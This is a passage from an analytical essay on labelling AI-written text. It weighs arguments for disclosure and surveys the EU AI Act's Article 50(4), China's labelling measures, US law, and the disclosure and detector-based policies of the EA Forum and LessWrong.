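The obvious objection is that effort is not the same as quality, since people can work for weeks on nonsense and a model can explain something clearly in seconds. Boudry was at first impressed by a vivid essay about France that Pangram later attributed almost entirely to AI, and no commenter seemed to have noticed. If those readers enjoyed the essay and learned something from it, it is hard to see what they lost.

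Readers of the essay may have learned things that weren't true. When Boudry asked Claude to check it, Claude reported many slight distortions and errors of chronology, though he didn't verify them all. More generally, readers have to decide how hard to work on a text before they know how good it is, and the author's effort is one of the few clues they have. That clue becomes less useful once they have found the text to be good. Readers need little charity to follow a clear explanation they can check, so this argument applies mostly to difficult writing.

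It also applies less to authors who worked hard on their instructions to the model. Boudry therefore asks authors to publish their prompts. In *just posting some prompts*, Jacob Falkovich goes further and asks why an author who has told Claude exactly what to say doesn't publish those instructions instead. A text may come out of a long exchange, and then no single prompt would show how the author arrived at it. But even a long transcript would give sceptical readers some idea of how much the author contributed.

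### What to read at all

Readers can read only a tiny part of what people publish, so they have to choose what to read before they know what it contains. In the July 2026 Daily Nous post, Schwitzgebel calls the information they use to choose "evidence about evidence". If an expert chose the words, readers have some reason to think the view deserves attention, even if a model could have produced the same text.

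Some readers already avoid text they know involved AI. Willison (2026) quotes the investor Paul Graham as saying he has never knowingly finished reading an email that AI wrote and a person signed. The philosopher Patrick Lin says in a comment on the Daily Nous post that he avoids AI-assisted contributions to discussions, partly because someone with a chatbot can produce weak arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

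Another commenter, Dale Miller, said that human authorship may be a useful sign when he comes across an unknown manuscript online, but that acceptance by the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that authorship hardly matters. A third commenter replied that papers in the best journals still vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the subject far longer than any reviewer.

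For newspapers, the strength of Miller's objection depends on how carefully editors examine the text. Reviewers at a philosophy journal examine the argument, whereas Gigot chose Druckenmiller's column largely for its author's standing. If editors select columns by who signed them, readers learn little about the text from its publication beyond who signed it, so they still have reason to ask what the signatory contributed.

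Matthew Braham, also commenting on Daily Nous, asked whether philosophers would refuse to read an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis. They shouldn't, but labelling the solution as AI-written wouldn't require them to refuse. Mathematicians could check the proof and would have good reason to. Readers need clues about authorship more when checking is slow and they have many texts to choose from.

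Choosing what to read is different from deciding what is true. In *So yeah it was written using AI*, the software developer Hubert (2026) is happy for people to ignore machine-written opinion, and he rejects some AI-written code himself. He objects when people declare an article's premise wrong because the AI detector Pangram flagged the text. Judging a claim by its source instead of the reasons for it is known as the genetic fallacy, and Hubert is right that a flag doesn't refute what an article says.

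The source of a claim can be evidence of whether it is true when the text gives no reasons for it. If a column gives an unsourced statistic, readers can only judge it by how likely the author is to have got it right, and knowing whether a model wrote the column may help a little. It doesn't help them judge an argument whose steps are all on the page.

### Where to check

A label can also warn readers to be careful. Boudry's essay opens with Petra De Sutter, then rector of his university, whose AI-written inaugural address contained four quotations, three of them invented. It also mentions a database of more than 1,800 court filings that contain AI-fabricated material. *Why a careless use of AI tools may contribute to an epistemological crisis* identifies two problems that make such mistakes dangerous: machine text is unreliable, and people can't distinguish it from human text. Disclosure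 solves only the second, but readers who know that a machine wrote a text can guard against the first.

Boudry notes that invented quotations have become rarer as models have improved. A label will therefore become a weaker warning, and even now the experiments haven't found that labels improve discernment. The best reply is that readers can use a label to decide what to look up instead of what to believe. In the small Dutch study by Prajod and colleagues, participants checked sources more often when articles carried a notice, though the order of the sessions might explain that. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot without checking sources. One writer told Boudry that almost everything a co-author had produced with AI was "very slightly wrong".

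However, a label on the wording can miss these errors. If a columnist asks a model for a quotation and puts it in a sentence they wrote themselves, the column is AI-assisted at most, but the quotation may still be invented. To know what to check, readers need to be told which facts came from a model and who verified them. An editor helps readers more by verifying those facts before publication than by adding any notice.

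### What a label costs and what it leaves out

Schilke and Reimann found that authors who disclose their use of AI usually lose some trust. Those who conceal it lose nothing unless someone exposes them. Danco (2026), in *This Essay is 10% AI Generated*, calls the verdict "100% of this text is AI" a new "Scarlet Letter". The essay appeared on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but people without that interest share the concern. Hanania, in *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, describes how someone posted a Monet painting as AI-generated and people promptly found reasons why it was worse than a real one, so a label can evidently make people see faults that aren't there.

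In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at another university, Vanderbilt University sent students a message about caring for one another, with a note in tiny type that it had paraphrased the text from ChatGPT. Students were outraged, and the university apologised and opened an ethics investigation. The students were angry about how the university had produced the message, though administrators elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that they should leave out the note. Without it, students would have taken the message for the administrators' own reflection on the deaths, which is the sort of mistake that TsviBT objects to.

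The penalty is harder to defend for people writing in a second language. Fourie expects researchers in this position to gain the most from AI drafting, because their difficulty with English is unrelated to the quality of their evidence. A label would reduce that gain. Light proofreading needn't require one, and Boudry, who isn't a native speaker, says that polishing his essays with AI has never led Pangram to flag them. But someone who drafts in Spanish and has a model write the English version would have to disclose more than Boudry does, even if the thinking were entirely their own.

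A notice that explains how AI was used ("I wrote this in Spanish and a model translated it") might lead readers to judge the text less harshly, though experiments on softer wording have given mixed results. Some unfairness would probably remain, but leaving labels off doesn't remove it, because readers then suspect everyone, including second-language authors who used no AI.

Eli Alshanetsky, another of the Daily Nous commenters, argues that editors have no public way to verify who worded a paper, so a rule requiring human authorship would rest on pledges and editors' instincts. That would favour authors the editors already trust. This is a better objection to banning machine-written text than to disclosing it, because an author who discloses doesn't have to prove anything. But without a way to verify authorship, disclosure would depend heavily on goodwill.

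It is also unclear what writers should disclose. Gigot complains, in To Vima's summary, that a yes-or-no question about "using AI" is too simple, and mentions the columnist Megan McArdle, who uses a model as a sounding board. Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it, and edits the result. He objected that LessWrong's label would group this with text nobody had thought about, and that readers would take it to mean "this is LLM slop which you should ignore". Moderators told him his posts didn't need the label, which suggests the written rule was too broad.

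Nanda would have preferred a range of labels, and Chua likes a system of numbered levels that a master's programme in Dublin uses for coursework. A moderator answered Nanda that a label such as "50% AI written" wouldn't help, because readers still couldn't tell which statements came from the author's own experience. Each reason for disclosure in fact calls for different information:

| Reason | What readers need to know |
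|---|---|
| Testimony | Whether the author believes the claims, as confidently as the text puts them, and will answer for them |
| Charity | Whether someone understood the text and worked through it |
| Attention | Whose judgement shaped the argument |
| Reliability | Which facts came from a model, and who checked them |

A detector can't supply much of this because, as *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (2026) stresses, it only detects who put the words together. Readers have to ask the author about the rest.

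A two-sentence note from the author could cover most of the table. A columnist might write, "I drafted this column and had a model cut it by half. I checked the figures afterwards and stand by every claim." Anika Collier Navaroli, a columnist who uses AI as a thesaurus and spellchecker, similarly suggests that writers briefly give their reasons for using a tool. Readers would have to trust such a statement, but a false one would be a clear lie, which is easier to hold against an author than silence.

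### Whether a warier public could be worth it

Defenders of unlabelled text could accept all these arguments and still say that a warier public matters more. According to Boudry's essay, for example, Cowen was impressed several times by an author's learning, only to find that the text was AI-generated, and he then got better at spotting the signs.

Any readers who learn scepticism from unlabelled machine-written text are mostly not the ones it misleads. A reader who mistakes a model's confidence for an economist's doesn't benefit when someone else notices the dashes that suggest a machine wrote the text. That might be acceptable if the benefit to others were large enough, but no experiment has yet found that unlabelled machine-written text makes readers better at judging other writing.

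The wariness is also partly harmful. A reader who has learned to doubt fluent prose may stop working through difficult passages and stop giving unknown authors a chance. Boudry and Cantrill want to protect readers' willingness to do both. The wariness that defenders hope for as a benefit is therefore the same harm predicted in the charity argument, unless readers become wary only of authors who don't deserve their effort.

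Any benefit unlabelled AI text has in teaching readers scepticism should shrink as models improve. Cowen looks forward to machine writing good enough to fool him, but readers can't learn scepticism from a text that fools them completely, and they would still be mistaken about whose claims they were trusting.

Disclosure could teach more people how easily a model can imitate an author they know. Boudry once answered an AI-generated critique of his work with a rebuttal that Claude had written in his style, and had Claude reveal this in the last paragraph. He says he has been told that most readers suspected nothing until then. Without the disclosure, only the few who noticed would have learned from it. But because the disclosure came at the end, anyone who stopped reading earlier was misled.

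A newspaper could print two short columns on the same subject, announce that a model wrote one of them, and reveal which one on another page. Readers would know from the start that they were being tested, and those who guessed wrong would learn that they can't rely on style. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran a similar test with pictures, after which its readers' trust in good and bad sources fell by similar amounts. A newspaper that tried this with columns would do well to explain how it checks the claims in them, so that readers have something better than style to judge by.

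## Disclosure rules in law and on forums

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter such text must disclose that it is artificial, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper therefore doesn't have to label a machine-written column that it has properly checked.

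### What counts as public-interest text and as review

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give the most detailed explanation of these terms. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Text is "published" if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. It "informs the public" if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, which includes opinion columns. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, and any economic or financial development that people might debate. Fantasy novels and most product descriptions fall outside the rule.

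The Commission sets a fairly high standard for human review. Somebody with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. It isn't enough to correct the spelling, have an editorial policy, run the text through another AI system or approve it after a quick look. The publisher must also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.

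The duty to label falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that decides whether and how to use the AI system. A newspaper is the deployer when its own journalists use a model on its behalf. A platform that only carries other people's text isn't a deployer, and the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. EU law would therefore not require labels on most of the machine-written forum comments that put Brennan off reading them.

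### A column drafted by a model and edited by staff

Suppose a columnist has a model draft a signed column about interest rates, and the newspaper's staff edit it. The column is published text that informs the public on a matter of public interest, so whether it needs a label depends on the editing:

| What happens to the draft | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| An editor checks the facts and argument, and the newspaper takes responsibility | No |
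| An editor corrects only grammar and spelling | Yes |
| Another AI system edits it and a person skims the result | Yes |
| An editor checks it, then a model rewrites several paragraphs | Yes, unless someone reviews it again |
| The columnist publishes it on a professional blog without checking it | Yes |
| The columnist checks it carefully and publishes it on the same blog, with contact details | Probably not |

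The last answer is less certain than the others because the Commission gives no example of an author reviewing their own machine-written text. It does allow individuals to act as reviewers and to take responsibility for a text, so an economist who does both for a model's draft seems to meet the conditions.

The first five answers don't depend on the columnist's signature. Under Article 50(4), it doesn't matter whether the named author holds the opinions in the column or had the idea for it. Gigot's two tests for Druckenmiller's column, an original argument and an author with the standing to make it, therefore wouldn't qualify it for the exemption by themselves, but ordinary fact-checking by his editors probably would. Similarly, if the *Financial Times* had checked the substance of Hausmann's column, EU law wouldn't have required the note the newspaper added.

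Guest columns raise a further problem, because the guest may use a model without telling the newspaper. The Commission says that a company which commissions an advertisement isn't a deployer if it has no control over whether and how the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, the guest may be the deployer if the newspaper doesn't know about the model. The exemption still applies if the editors check the substance, because it doesn't require them to know that a model wrote the text. But if they check only the grammar, the guest may have to label the column and would need the newspaper to print the label.

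### What readers can infer from a missing label

Under this rule, readers can't tell whether an unlabelled column was written by a person or written by a machine and then checked. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) contrasts the rule with Anthropic's watermark, which software can detect even in text that Claude only proofread. An email that a person wrote can therefore carry a hidden watermark, while a newspaper article written entirely by a model can appear without a visible label.

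The exemption makes sense if a label is meant to warn readers that nobody has checked the facts, but less sense if, as the testimony argument holds, readers also want to know whether the named author believes what the column says.

Readers could easily misunderstand the rule. When the code of practice for Article 50 came out in June, the European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), said that machine-written text on matters of public interest "must be clearly labelled" but didn't mention the exemption. Someone who read only that might take an unlabelled column for human work, a mistake that research on the implied truth effect would predict.

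Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) predicts that the new rules will significantly affect journalism, though not immediately. Newspapers that edit properly will rarely have to print a label, so the rules may have little effect on labelling there. They could matter more to publishers that put out a model's text unread, who now have to label it or start checking it, either of which would help readers.

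Enforcing the rule will be difficult, because outsiders can't see whether an editor examined a column or just approved it. The code of practice doesn't require publishers to document each review. A false claim in an article doesn't prove that nobody checked it, since editors also miss errors in human writing. But anyone can complain to the national authorities, who can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a local publisher with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €60,000.

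### The date of application and the code of practice

The duty to label text has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the AI Act, which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed several other duties. The only part of Article 50 it postponed was the separate duty of AI companies to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output. Newspapers got no extra time to start labelling text, although they don't have to label anything they published before 2 August. The rule does cover a column that a model wrote in July and a newspaper printed in September.

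The code of practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission has confirmed that it is adequate. Publishers who sign it agree to put a label containing the letters "AI" where readers will see it at once, such as near the headline. They can use a free EU icon, which has separate versions for "generated" and "modified" content. Having two versions should help, since Altay and Gilardi found that readers assume full automation when they see "AI-generated" without an explanation. But readers still couldn't tell from "modified" whether a model had shortened a column or changed its conclusion.

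Newspapers have little reason to sign the code. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exemption. The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the part of the code about labels. They include a few news publishers, such as 15min, Delfi and Lrytas in Lithuania and Alter Ego Media in Greece, but not the *Financial Times* or any large American newspaper.

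### China and the United States

China gives platforms a much larger role. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services covered by the measures must add a visible notice to the text they generate and a hidden label to the file's metadata. People who post machine-written text online must declare it. A platform then chooses between three notices, depending on what it knows:

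- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform states that it is.
- If the metadata doesn't, but the user has declared it, the platform states that the content may be AI-generated.
- If the platform has only found traces of machine generation itself, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

Unlike the EU's rules, the measures do not exempt text that an editor has reviewed. But users can ask an AI service for text without the visible notice, as long as they accept responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months. Metadata also disappears when somebody copies text into a new document, so for ordinary prose the platform will often have to rely on the user's honesty or a detector.

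The three notices show how strong the evidence of AI generation is, which a plain "AI-generated" label doesn't. It is unclear whether readers notice the difference or judge claims better because of it. In Lin and Zhang's experiment in China, a notice stating that software had detected AI generation made participants worse at telling correct posts from false ones. The experiment predated the measures and didn't compare different degrees of certainty.

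The United States has no national rule on labelling machine-written text, and state laws tend to focus on other media. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, covers images, video and audio but not text. The NY FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in New York in early 2026, would go further than Article 50(4), which lets European publishers choose between reviewing and labelling. As introduced, the bill would require news organisations both to label content that generative AI had substantially written and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication.

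A US law requiring publishers to label AI-generated text would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Publishers could cite that ruling to argue that the state may not tell them what to print, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a short factual notice is a lighter burden than a candidate's reply.

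### Eight weeks of author disclosure on the EA Forum

Online forums have set stricter rules than the law, and two of them have revised those rules after seeing how users behaved. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. On 7 May 2026 it began requiring authors to disclose at the top of a post if a model had written a large part of it. Authors who had used a model only for feedback, research or correcting grammar didn't need to disclose it.

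Tremlett and Francis (2026) present this as a compromise in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*. They didn't want to ban machine-written text, because some authors find models helpful for expressing their ideas and some readers don't mind the result. But they didn't want to leave everything to readers' votes either. They had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a few bullet points' worth of ideas surrounded by repetition, which readers discovered only after spending time on them.

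Users objected almost immediately to where the notice was placed. Austin argued that an essay's first line should draw readers in. Tremlett replied that disclosure is for readers, who could waste a lot of attention if they learned of the machine's role only halfway through. Austin agreed that disclosure is for readers, but as a reader he was tired of skipping sentences in which writers admitted to using a model for copy-editing. He suspected that the forum's reminder was scaring people into disclosing every use.

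Owen Cotton-Barratt thought a notice at the top implied the author had done something slightly wrong. To avoid the notice, authors might not use a model even when one would improve their posts. Tremlett confirmed that he had partly meant to discourage machine drafting a little, though he expected this to make few posts worse. Cotton-Barratt suggested replacing the notice with a short scale, from "zero" to "major", that readers could expand for details.

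Brad West objected that the policy requires no disclosure from an author who repeats a model's faulty research in their own words, but requires a notice from one who works through many drafts with a model and checks every claim. Nick Laing answered that he cares about more than the quality of the reasoning. He also wants to know whether he is talking to a person, and readers can't find that out from the text the way they can spot a bad argument. West's objection is a good one if the label is meant to indicate reliability, but it doesn't affect Laing's reason for wanting a label.

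### The switch to automatic labels

On 3 July the moderators dropped the requirement. Tremlett and Francis give two reasons. Some authors were disclosing when they didn't need to, including people who hadn't used AI at all. Others were understating their use, opening low-effort machine-written posts by claiming to have substantially edited and endorsed the text. The second problem matters more, because readers would probably have trusted those posts less without the disclosure.

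Pangram now scans every post, and the forum assigns one of four results: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators use broad bands to avoid depending on the exact score. They set the boundaries so that some posts with a little machine writing get no label, which should also reduce false accusations. Comments and short posts get no automatic label, though the moderators would like authors to disclose AI use in them.

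Authors can preview the label by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. If they disagree with it, they can contact the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. The preview lets authors object before anyone else sees a mistaken label, but it also lets them keep rewording a machine-written post until the label disappears.

The new system answers several of the complaints. Authors no longer have to write a sentence at the top, and the labels distinguish between amounts of machine writing. But readers learn less about how the author worked. Authors can still explain that in an optional note.

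The moderators found Pangram "remarkably accurate" when they used it privately to decide who should have disclosed AI use. They don't report how many posts they checked or how they established who had written them. If they compared its results with their own impressions, they and the tool could have been wrong about the same posts.

It is also hard to tell from eight weeks whether author disclosure had failed or people were still learning the rule. Laing expected the needless notices to stop once authors realised they weren't required, and on 11 May Tremlett had seen only one. The understated disclosures seem less likely to have stopped with time, because those authors had something to gain.

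### Marked blocks on LessWrong

LessWrong's first policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), required established users to vouch for everything in a post and to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, or at least 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. Authors also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, and first-time authors couldn't use AI text at all.

Nobody could check the 20 minutes, so in practice the moderators judged posts by their style. They later admitted that this had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. In a comment under the 2025 policy, a moderator said that new submissions had become much harder to tell from human writing within a month or two, and expected that moderators would soon be unable to tell the difference.

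In March 2026 LessWrong replaced its earlier policy with a rule about where machine text may appear. Authors must put it in a marked block whose heading names the model. Outside these blocks, they may use facts and arguments that a model helped to find, but not the model's wording. They may accept a few suggested changes to individual sentences, but if a model has rewritten several sentences in a row, that text belongs in a block. Software scores each new post and automatically rejects it if too much unmarked text looks machine-written. This check now applies to established users as well as new ones.

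The moderators' main reason is that readers should be able to take everything outside the blocks as the author's own word. They also distrust AI editing, because a model often changes the meaning of a sentence slightly while improving its style, and authors tend not to notice. One user's experience supports them. He had been dictating drafts, having Claude tidy them and editing the results, and told the moderators that the outcome was no worse than his usual writing. He later returned to say that he had reread the tidied drafts, found them basically useless and was rewriting everything by hand. (He blamed his dictation more than Claude.)

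Users had opposite complaints about the blocks. Nanda, who feared that readers would dismiss his posts as slop, found the format intrusive. Several others had trouble telling the blocks from ordinary text, because they differed mainly in typeface. One at first thought only one paragraph of a longer block was machine-written, and another reads the site through a news reader that removes the marking. A label can thus harm an author's reputation with readers who see it and still fail to inform the rest.

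Other users said that text written with a model is hard to separate into human and machine passages. The rule against borrowed wording is especially awkward for people who talk an idea through with a model and then write the post themselves, since they may repeat a phrase without remembering where it came from. One user welcomed the difficulty because having to ask which parts of a sentence were their own helped them think more clearly.

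### Labels from authors, publishers and detectors

The laws and forum policies rely on three sources of information, which fail in different ways:

| Who supplies the label | Who bears the cost | Likely errors | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Authors who disclose honestly | Understated and needless disclosures | How the author used the model |
| Publisher | Editors, who have to ask and check | Missed cases when authors conceal their AI use | What the publisher knows, and who checked the text |
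| Detector | Writers it misjudges, and moderators who settle disputes | False flags, and machine text edited to pass | Roughly how much of the wording is a model's |

Even if few authors lie, author labels can mislead readers about quality, because the people who disclose are likely to be the more conscientious ones and their posts may be better than the machine-written posts without a label. Suppose a forum has 30 machine-written posts (all figures are invented). Careful authors published 15 of them, and 12 of those are worth reading. Careless authors published the other 15, and only three of those are worth reading. If the careful authors label all their posts and the careless ones label only five of theirs, with the same share of good posts among those five, 13 of the 20 labelled posts are worth reading, compared with 2 of the 10 unlabelled ones. A reader who skips every labelled post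 would miss 13 of the 15 good machine-written posts and still see eight of the 15 bad ones.

A detector that catches both kinds equally would avoid this problem, because its label wouldn't depend on the author's honesty. But it can also flag human writing, and the consequences depend on how the forum uses the result. On the EA Forum, a wrongly flagged post stays up with a label that may put readers off. On LessWrong, it doesn't appear unless a moderator steps in. Blocking the post harms the author more than labelling it, but the accusation isn't public.

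Publishers are in the best position to combine different sources of evidence about authorship. An editor can run a detector, ask the author about a high score and check the facts whatever the answer. A local newspaper may not have time for this, and a forum couldn't do it for hundreds of new posts. Under Article 50(4), an editor who does all of this does not have to tell readers what they found, because this review removes the duty to label.

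Neither forum has run a controlled experiment, so their moderators can report which disclosures they saw, but not whether labels changed what readers believed or helped them choose posts better. The EA Forum's moderators were also moving more weak posts off the front page at the same time, so an improvement in what people read there wouldn't show that the labels had worked. Software now assigns the labels, so the forum could show them to a random half of its readers and compare how long each half spends on the labelled posts, how they vote, and whether they treat the unlabelled ones differently.
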